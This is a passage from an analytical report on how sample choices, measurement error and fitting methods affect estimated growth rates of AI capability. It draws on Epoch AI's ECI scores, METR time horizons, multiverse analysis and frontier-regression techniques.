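The measure used to select frontier models can also determine which labs are included. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Using that threshold to select frontier models would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the resulting trend would mainly describe its competitors.

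### Leaving out Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers have not set any of the overall records in Epoch AI's table, so leaving them out does not change a trend fitted to record-holders, but it does affect other samples. Chinese developers made 5 of the 33 models listed for the first half of 2025 and 18 of the 41 for the first half of 2026. Between those periods, the median score rose by 9.7 points. Without Chinese models, it rose by 14.6, almost as much as the best score (own calculations). The growing share of Chinese models in the list therefore explains most of the difference in growth between typical and leading models over that year.

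A trend fitted only to Chinese developers' models measures how fast the best Chinese model improves. The scores of the ten models that set Chinese records between May 2025 and May 2026, from an updated DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3.7-Max, rose by 10.2 points a year. Overall records rose by 15.9 points a year over the same period, which suggests that Chinese labs were falling behind.

Two more months of data weaken that conclusion. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, almost 4 points above the previous Chinese record. Including it raises the Chinese slope to 11.7 points a year. Between late May 2025 and mid-July 2026, the best Chinese score and the best overall score both rose by 15.4 points (own calculations). The fitted slope is still lower for Chinese labs because they trailed further behind for most of the period.

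Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only partly. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models, while some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed. But Chinese labs strongly affect the trend for open-weight models. The following results show how they affect the fitted growth in the best open-weight score from July 2024 to August 2025 (own calculations).

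| Open-weight models included | Record-holders | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | Llama 3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-72B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 (January and May 2025), Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 17.3 |
| Without Chinese developers | Llama 3.1-405B, Phi-4, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small, gpt-oss-120b | 9.5 |

The open-weight records with and without Chinese models start with the same Meta model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 139.7 points in January 2025, but without Chinese models the record did not pass that level until OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August. An analyst who excludes Chinese labs would badly underestimate how soon anyone can download a model with a given capability.

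Open-weight scores may also overstate the models' capability. Epoch AI's explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If this tuning has increased over time, the open-weight trend is too steep and the gap to closed models appears to close faster than it does.

### Late entrants and missing early scores

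A lab that enters the field late can improve quickly at first because it can use methods others have already developed. xAI's records in Epoch AI's table rose by 24 points a year from Grok-2 in December 2024 to Grok 4 in July 2025, then by only 8 points a year from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (own calculations). Each slope comes from four models. A forecast based on the first seven months would have projected xAI's catch-up pace forward as its normal pace.

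Late entrants also distort an average across labs. If two established labs both stand at 150 points and a newcomer enters at 135, the average drops to 145 even though no model has become worse. As the newcomer quickly catches up, the average rises faster than either established lab's score. An analyst can avoid both effects by fixing the group of labs at the start, but the average will then leave out any newcomer that later takes the lead.

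Missing data on a lab's early models affects its trend differently from a late entry into the market. Anthropic released Claude 1 in March 2023, but Epoch AI's table has no score for it, so Anthropic's series begins with Claude 2 in July. If Claude 1 had scored as well as Claude 2, Anthropic's early slope would be 9.3 points a year instead of 11.1, and its later speed-up would be 1.7-fold instead of 1.4-fold. Leaving out a strong early model makes a lab seem to have started lower and improved faster, which hides part of any later acceleration. The same would happen to OpenAI's series if GPT-4's first score were missing.

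Google's series omits Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its strongest model from December 2023, and includes the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro. The omission matters less because December 2023 is near the middle of Google's early period. If Ultra had scored 5 points more than Pro, Google's early slope would fall only from 13.9 to 13.1 points a year (own calculation).

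## How large are these effects beside measurement error, and what do they do to forecasts?

A fitted growth rate is uncertain because the models' scores contain errors and because another analyst might have chosen different models. Published intervals usually cover only the errors in the scores.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. It comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. In each round, a computer randomly draws families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. At each level, some items can appear several times and others not at all. The computer then recalculates the time horizons and fits a new line. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for METR's original trend.

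Every round uses the same models and start date. An analyst can also resample the models, as Kwa and colleagues did in a separate test of their forecast. With their 12 frontier models, about 35% of such samples would leave out GPT-2 (own calculation). Resampling shows how much the line depends on individual models, but it doesn't account for models that METR never tested or for a different rule for choosing frontier models.

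### Errors that tilt the line

Errors in the scores affect the growth rate only if they change over time. For horizons on a logarithmic scale,

fitted slope = true slope + slope of the errors against release date

An error shared equally by all models does not change the fitted growth rate, because it has a slope of zero. Many of METR's errors are partly shared, because models tend to succeed at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates.

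Errors shared by all models can be large. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the variation in people's working speed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, a less uniform change. But even if the increase rose steadily from 28% for the original GPT-4 to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5, growth since 2023 would be only about 3% faster (own calculation). ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the fitted growth rate.

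The human times in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates, and their errors seem to tilt the fitted trend. Kwa and colleagues had people attempt four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. The estimates therefore seem too low mainly for easy tasks, which shortens the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones.

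For the six models that Kwa and colleagues compared, the time horizon doubles every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 155 days on METR's tasks (own calculation). Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 has a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Real differences between the tasks may explain part of the difference in doubling times.

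A tilting error matters less when the horizons cover a wide range. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even timing errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much. But most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

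Suppose Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon is half of METR's estimate, and the estimates for GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are correct. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would have doubled 12.2 times instead of the estimated 13.2, so the true doubling time would be 8% longer than the estimated one. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it would have doubled 1.4 times instead of 2.4, so the true doubling time would be 71% longer (own calculations).

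### METR's tests of its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its modeling assumptions affect its time horizon estimates. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake in the fit | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using another success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
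| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | About 30% lower for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Using a different set of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

The mistake was a penalty that made METR's success curves too shallow. It tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. If correcting it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, with the reduction growing steadily between them, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen by about 5% (own calculation). METR's fit to data through April 2026, which also includes newer models, gives a doubling time of about 129 days, according to a chart by the writer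 Poleg, almost the same as the 131 days METR reported in January.

Leaving out public tasks checks for cheating, because developers could have trained a model on tasks whose solutions are online. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a small set of long AI research tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%.

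Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 also seems to be especially good at optimization, which these tasks require.

The effect on the growth rate depends on the length of the sample. In a fit to seven record-holders from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, using the lower horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time only from 132 to 137 days. In a fit to the five of them released since the start of 2025, it lengthens from 109 to 131 days. (These are own calculations, with METR's January estimates for the other models.)

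Noise in the human times is harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Even random errors bias the top of the range upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. The strongest models therefore appear to complete longer tasks than they really do.

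METR estimated the size of this bias by adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The estimate is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The adjustment made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so if the bias is real, it makes the recent trend too steep.

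These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together. When METR both adjusted for noise and left out public tasks, its estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes across four success curves, less than half the published figure. METR still considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any of these modeling assumptions.

### Other benchmarks give other rates

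Growth rates can differ greatly between benchmarks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and computer use. METR put the median doubling time at about 4 months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly than the rest, and the article gives its doubling time as about 20 months.

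Models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer-use tasks than on software and reasoning tasks, but they grew at a similar rate. A large difference in level (a shift) can therefore come with little difference in growth rate (a tilt).

The comparison predates GPT-5, so its rates are not current, and METR warns that each rate is noisy. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which does not show how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For those benchmarks, METR assumed that success falls as fast as it does on METR's own tasks.

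Part of the spread also comes from which models each benchmark includes. METR compared two sources of data on AIME, a mathematics contest, and found faster growth in one, probably because it lacked some models from early 2024. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the series began with Claude 3 Haiku. The larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much higher, and starting a series too low makes the fitted growth too fast. METR adds that people may tend to create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make fast growth look more common than it is.

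### From a doubling time to a date

A forecast multiplies the doubling time D by the number of doublings still needed:

time to threshold = D · log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from a horizon of 16 hours to 167 hours, a month of work, takes 3.38 doublings. The table gives the number of days needed to reach each threshold from 16 hours, using METR's doubling times for samples starting in 2024, 2023 and 2019 (own calculations).

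| Target horizon | Doublings | At 88.6 days | At 130.8 days | At 196.5 days | Gap between fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a work week) | 1.3 | 117 | 173 | 260 | 143 |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 300 | 443 | 665 | 365 |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 617 | 911 | 1,369 | 752 |
| 250,000 hours (125 work years) | 13.9 | 1,234 | 1,822 | 2,738 | 1,503 |

The gap between the fastest and slowest forecasts grows by 108 days with each doubling of task length. It is less than five months for tasks that take a work week but more than four years for tasks that take 125 work years.

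The 16-hour starting point is the longest horizon METR's older tasks could reliably measure, and the best models have since passed it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 to 167 hours in about 7.4 months (own calculation).

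An error in the current horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount whatever the threshold. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, reaching the threshold takes exactly one more doubling, which adds 131 days at the middle rate. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left, so its effect grows with the threshold.

Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. For forecasts several doublings ahead, the sample of models used to fit the growth rate is therefore a bigger concern than the latest model's exact score.

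An interval around a single fit does not include the uncertainty from the choice of start year. With METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, the one-month horizon would be reached 362 to 545 days after the 16-hour horizon (own calculation). The forecasts from the other two start years, 300 and 665 days, both fall outside that range.

The same thing happened in the original forecast by Kwa and colleagues. Using models released since 2019, they expected a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025, they put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that their intervals left out most of the uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work. All these forecasts also assume steady exponential growth, although curves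 that fit the past equally well can give very different dates.

### Comparing the sizes

The testing software also affects the growth rate. METR (2026) ran five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, on the same set of old tasks with its previous and its new testing software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but chance differences between attempts also contributed to the changes. The doubling time across the five models was 122 days with the old software and 105 days with the new (own calculation).

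The table compares this change with others that affect the doubling time of METR's horizons. The ratios are own calculations.

| Change | Doubling times, in days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting in 2019 or in 2024 | 196.5 and 88.6 | 2.2 |
| METR's tasks or SWE-bench Verified, same six models | 155 and 70 | 2.2 |
| Upper or lower end of METR's interval, since 2023 | 161 and 107 | 1.5 |
| Older or newer METR tasks, since 2023 | 165.3 and 130.8 | 1.3 |
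| Lower or published horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, since 2025 | 131 and 109 | 1.2 |
| Old or new testing software, five models | 122 and 105 | 1.2 |
| Lower or published horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, since 2023 | 137 and 132 | 1.04 |

The third row covers a 95% range of possible results, while the others each compare two particular choices. Chance can also contribute to the difference between two choices, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Still, it suggests that the start date matters more than the measurement error METR reports for its trend since 2023. In very short samples, such as the earlier example with four models from 2025, measurement error can matter as much as the start date.

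The other measures have different scales and intervals, so each needs its own comparison. For training compute, Epoch AI's switch to the top-ten rule made the slope 27% steeper, while the upper end of the slope's 90% interval under that rule is only about 10% steeper than the lower end.

On the ECI, starting the reasoning trend with GPT-5 instead of o1-mini adds 2.5 points a year, and the margin of error for all 13 models spans 2.8 points. The choice of sample and the errors in the scores therefore add similar amounts of uncertainty to the recent pace. Both affect the estimated speed-up much more, because it depends heavily on GPT-4.

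## Which practices make a fitted growth rate more trustworthy?

Fitting a trend requires choosing which models to include. In the following procedure, the analyst makes these choices before knowing how they affect the fitted growth rate, then reports the rates that other reasonable choices would have given.

1. Name the estimand, such as the pace of the best model that customers can use.
2. Fix the frontier rule, the window, the type of date and the labs before new scores arrive.
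3. Publish a list of the models left out, with the reason for each.
4. Fit every defensible specification, not only the preferred one.
5. Drop each model in turn, then each lab.
6. Test the fitted line on models released later.
7. Report the range of results beside the headline figure.

The estimand comes first because it determines which other choices make sense. An analyst who wants to measure how fast the best available model improves might reasonably try both a record rule and a top-3 rule, but has no reason to try a median.

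The plan in the second step can be short, for example "ECI records from o1-mini onward, from all labs, dated by public release." It should also include the version of the score table and a rule for awkward cases, such as two versions of a model released on the same day. A crude rule is acceptable if it leaves no room for discretion, as when Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

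Epoch AI's table covers most of the third step, since it lists every scored model and marks those on the trend lines. It omits models without a score, such as Claude 1 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, although their absence changes the early slopes of their labs' trend lines. A list of exclusions should therefore include models the analyst wanted to use but could not get scores for.

### Dropping models and testing forecasts

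The scores of the 13 record-holding reasoning models in Epoch AI's data rise by 14.2 points a year. Removing one model at a time gives slopes between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year (own calculation), which makes the trend look very stable.

This test is too lenient because it keeps the other 12 models fixed. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below the earlier o1, but they would have counted as records if Epoch AI had never scored o1. Adding them raises the slope without o1 from 14.6 to 15.2 points a year. Reapplying the record rule after each removal widens the range of slopes to 13.6–15.2. Dropping whole labs in the same way gives slopes of 14.0–15.3 (own calculations).

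Forecasts are a stricter test, but checking them takes time. The table shows the ECI record that three lines, fitted to records up to Claude Fable 5, predict for 1 January 2027. The middle forecast is Epoch AI's, and the other two are our own calculations.

| First model in the sample | Slope, points per year | Forecast for 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.6 | 168.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.2 | 170.0 |
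| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 172.2 |

The forecasts are only 3.5 points apart, and a single new model's score has a standard error of about 2 points, so one record will not be enough to tell which line is best. The lines from o1-mini and GPT-5 move apart by only another 2.5 points each year, so the test will take several new models and probably more than a year.

The analyst should publish the forecast with a date and an interval, because otherwise almost any outcome can count as a success. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4 points for a record set on 1 January 2027. Its April 2026 test is quicker because it uses past scores, but it benefits from hindsight.

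### Fitting every defensible specification

Psychologists have worked out a systematic way to do the fourth step, called multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision and repeats the same analysis for every combination of options.

Steegen and colleagues reanalyzed a published finding that women's fertility affects how religious they say they are, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis had a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Steegen and colleagues found five reasonable ways to sort women into high and low fertility, two ways to estimate the date of the next period, three ways to define a relationship, three options for one exclusion rule, and two for another. Of the 180 possible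 combinations, 60 combined incompatible choices. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below 0.05. In the original researchers' second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05.

The method also shows which decisions matter. In the second study, the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could mean either single or in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues therefore recommend rewording the question, which would remove the choice. The equivalent for the ECI would be to collect more benchmark results for the early versions of GPT-4. A more precise score for that model would narrow the estimates of how much progress has sped up, which adding more specifications cannot do.

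A multiverse analysis is still needed when the plan is fixed in advance. Steegen and colleagues point out that a plan stops analysts from choosing an analysis based on the results, but the one it specifies may still be arbitrary. The second and fourth steps of the procedure therefore solve different problems.

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a closely related method of the same name. The analyst first lists all specifications that are justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant. The analyst then charts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath, so that readers can see which choices go with high or low estimates. Finally, the analyst runs a joint statistical test of all the specifications. Of three published findings about race or hurricane names, the method showed that one was robust,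 one was weak and one was not robust at all.

The joint test estimates how often results like those observed would arise if there were no effect. It is more useful for claims of acceleration than for growth rates, because "no effect" for a growth rate would mean no progress, which nobody believes. To test for acceleration, an analyst could simulate many series of models that improve at a constant pace, add realistic errors to their scores, and fit every specification to each series. If the simulated series often showed a speed-up in as many specifications as the real data do, the evidence for acceleration would be weak.

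### Twenty-nine teams with the same data

A single analyst who lists alternatives may still overlook choices that colleagues would make. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much analysts differ. They gave 29 teams the same records of soccer players and referees and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

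The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest skin tone than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not explain the differences well.

The full range of the 29 estimates exaggerates how much they disagree. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely uncertain, and the 95% interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 were all between 0.89 and 1.71. A report on a growth rate should also show how the estimates are distributed and how precise each one is, not only the lowest and highest.

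Some of the variation probably arose because the question was ambiguous. It could mean the simple difference in red cards between the two groups, or the difference between players who are alike in position and other respects. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of such factors, so they were not all estimating the same quantity. "How fast is AI improving?" is at least as vague, so 29 teams with Epoch AI's table would probably disagree too.

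### Methods for fitting an upper edge

Ordinary least squares draws a line through the middle of the points, so an analyst who wants the frontier has to discard most models first. Some other methods estimate the frontier directly from a wider sample.

One is quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett (1978) introduced in *Regression Quantiles*. It chooses the line that minimizes

Σ ρ(yᵢ − a − b · tᵢ), where ρ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1) · u if u < 0

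In quantile regression with τ = 0.9, a model one point above the line adds 0.9 to the total that the fit minimizes, and a model one point below adds 0.1. The fitted line therefore has about 10% of the models above it. With τ = 0.5, it runs through the median. An unusually high score has little effect, because raising the score of a model that is already above the line does not move the line.

Quantile regression assumes that the chosen quantile rises in a straight line. The quantile also depends on which models are included, so the method needs steady coverage as much as a median does.

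Quantile regression is much less informative with few models. For the 13 reasoning records, every value of τ from 0.86 upwards gives the same line, which passes through o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro with a slope of 14.1 points a year. The other 11 models only determine which two the line passes through. Removing GPT-5.5 Pro lowers the slope to 13.4, about twice the change it causes in the ordinary fit (own calculations).

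Stochastic frontier analysis comes from economics, where researchers use it to estimate how much a perfectly efficient firm could produce. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, split each firm's distance from the frontier into two parts. For AI models the equation would be

score = a + b · t + v − u

Here a + b · t is the frontier, v is measurement error, which can be positive or negative, and u is the model's shortfall from the frontier, which cannot be negative. Aigner and colleagues assumed that v follows a normal distribution and u follows a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero. This setup suits the ECI in principle, because a model can score above the frontier only through measurement error.

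The method assumes that the shortfall is unrelated to the measurement error. Its basic form also assumes that the distribution of shortfalls stays the same over time, but in Epoch AI's table the typical shortfall changed a great deal as small models disappeared from the list. An analyst who ignored this would mistake part of the change in coverage for progress at the frontier.

Only the shape of the scatter distinguishes the two parts, because shortfalls skew the errors downward (SAS, *Stochastic Frontier Production and Cost Models*). Ten to twenty models are too few to estimate skewness well. For the 13 reasoning records, it is close to zero (−0.07), and leaving out GPT-5 Pro changes it to +0.4 (own calculations). When the skew is positive, the best-fitting shortfall is zero and the method returns the ordinary least-squares line. Record-holders are also the wrong sample for this method,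 because the record rule has already removed most models with a large shortfall.

In *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, Schmidt and Sickles (1984) note that uncertainty about an individual firm's shortfall remains however large the sample is. Similarly, adding more models to the table would not show whether a particular model was weak or unlucky. The intervals around ECI scores help more, because the analyst can use them to estimate the size of v roughly without inferring it from the skew.

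A joint model uses that information directly. It treats each measured score as true ability plus error, and each true ability as a point near the trend:

score = ability + e, ability = a + b · t + w

The benchmark results determine the size of the errors e and how much AI models share them, while w allows an AI model's true ability to be above or below the trend. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, which found that four curves fit equally well, used a statistical model of this kind.

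Epoch AI refits the trend to each of 500 resampled versions of the index, then adds the scatter of the models around each line. Its forecast interval for 2027 therefore accounts for errors in the scores, but not for uncertainty about the rule for choosing frontier models, the start date or whether the trend is a straight line.

A joint model fitted to 13 AI models has difficulty separating w from e. The records deviate from their line by about 1.2 points, while the standard errors implied by their intervals range from 0.9 to 2.0 points (own calculations). Measurement error alone could therefore explain all the deviations, and the estimate of w depends largely on what the analyst assumes in advance. A joint model also pulls uncertain scores toward the trend, which is harmful if the trend has the wrong shape.

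For a sample this small, it is probably enough to fit an ordinary line through the records and refit it on resampled scores. Its slope is almost the same as that from quantile regression, and the choice of sample matters far more than the choice of fitting method.

### A specification table for the ECI

The table lists slopes for different rules, windows and labs (own calculations from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores).

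| Rule | Window | Labs | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall records | September 2024 to June 2026 | All | 14.2 |
| Overall records | September 2024 to June 2026 | Without OpenAI | 15.3 |
| Overall records | September 2024 to April 2026 | Without Anthropic | 14.0 |
| Overall records | August 2025 to June 2026 | All | 16.7 |
| Overall records | March 2023 to June 2026 | All | 13.6 |
| Overall records | February 2024 to June 2026 | All | 15.8 |
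| Daily record, carried forward | March 2023 to June 2026 | All | 12.4 |
| A lab's own records | April 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI | 14.4 |
| A lab's own records | February 2025 to June 2026 | Anthropic | 15.5 |
| Median new model | First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | All | 17.0 |
| Median new model | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | All | 9.7 |
| Median new model | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Without Chinese labs | 14.6 |

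A reader should first decide which quantity to estimate, then compare only the rows that describe it. For how fast the best score has risen since reasoning models appeared, those rows are the overall records that start in September 2024 or later. An analyst could report that the best score rose by 14.2 points a year, with a margin of 1.4 for the fit itself, and that other samples gave 14.0 to 16.7.

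The headline growth rate is near the bottom of that range, which a single symmetrical margin would hide. The results differ more because of the start date than the choice of labs. Starting later changes the slope by 2.5 points a year, while changing the labs changes it by at most 1.1.

The average of all 12 rows is 14.4 points a year. This is close to the headline rate but doesn't support it, because the average mixes rates for the best model, two companies and the typical release. It would change if the table had more rows for medians and fewer for records.

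Averaging growth rates is more reasonable when the specifications estimate the same quantity equally well, but few of these rows do. The records since March 2023 include the slow year after GPT-4, while those since February 2024 mostly exclude it, so an average of the two growth rates would describe neither period.

### Can the range itself mislead?

The analyst still has discretion over which specifications to include. Someone who wants a trend to look solid can vary the choices that hardly affect it, such as the N in a top-N rule, and leave out those that do. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that analysts can add or omit specifications selectively, and proposes asking many researchers to draw up the list. For AI trends, it would take less work to publish the scores, the code and the list of specifications, and invite other people to add their own.

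Steegen and colleagues accept that the list of specifications is subjective but argue that presenting a single result is much more misleading. This is a fair reply if the analyst explains the list, because a range from unexplained specifications can look more objective than it is.

The specifications also share most of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All eight records since GPT-5 are also among the 13 since o1-mini and the 18 since GPT-4. If the score of Claude Fable 5 were 2 points too low, correcting it would raise the slope in all three samples, by 0.2 points a year in the one that starts with GPT-4, 0.4 in the one that starts with o1-mini and 1.5 in the one that starts with GPT-5 (own calculation). Independent support has to come from other measures with different tasks, or from models released later.

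A poor specification can also make a good estimate look fragile. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) demonstrate this in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* with simulated data on inflammation and depression, in which they set the true effect to 0.20. Mechanically combining analysis choices produced 1,216 specifications with a median effect of only 0.01. Many of these used unreliable measurements or adjusted for the wrong variables. The researchers could justify only 12 of them, six for each of two competing theories.

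If an analyst makes five yes-or-no decisions and one answer is clearly better each time, only 1 of the 32 possible combinations avoids every inferior option. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore advise sorting the decisions first. The analysis should combine options that are equally good and leave out those that are clearly inferior. If nobody knows which option is better, the analyst should show the results for each one separately.

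The August 2025 start date in the specification table is one such case. No known change in how developers build models justifies starting with GPT-5, and the sample has only eight models. Leaving out that row narrows the range for the best model's recent pace from 14.0–16.7 to 14.0–15.3 points a year. But if progress sped up in late 2025, that row would be the most informative one. An analyst who leaves it out of the range should still publish its slope and explain why it was left out.
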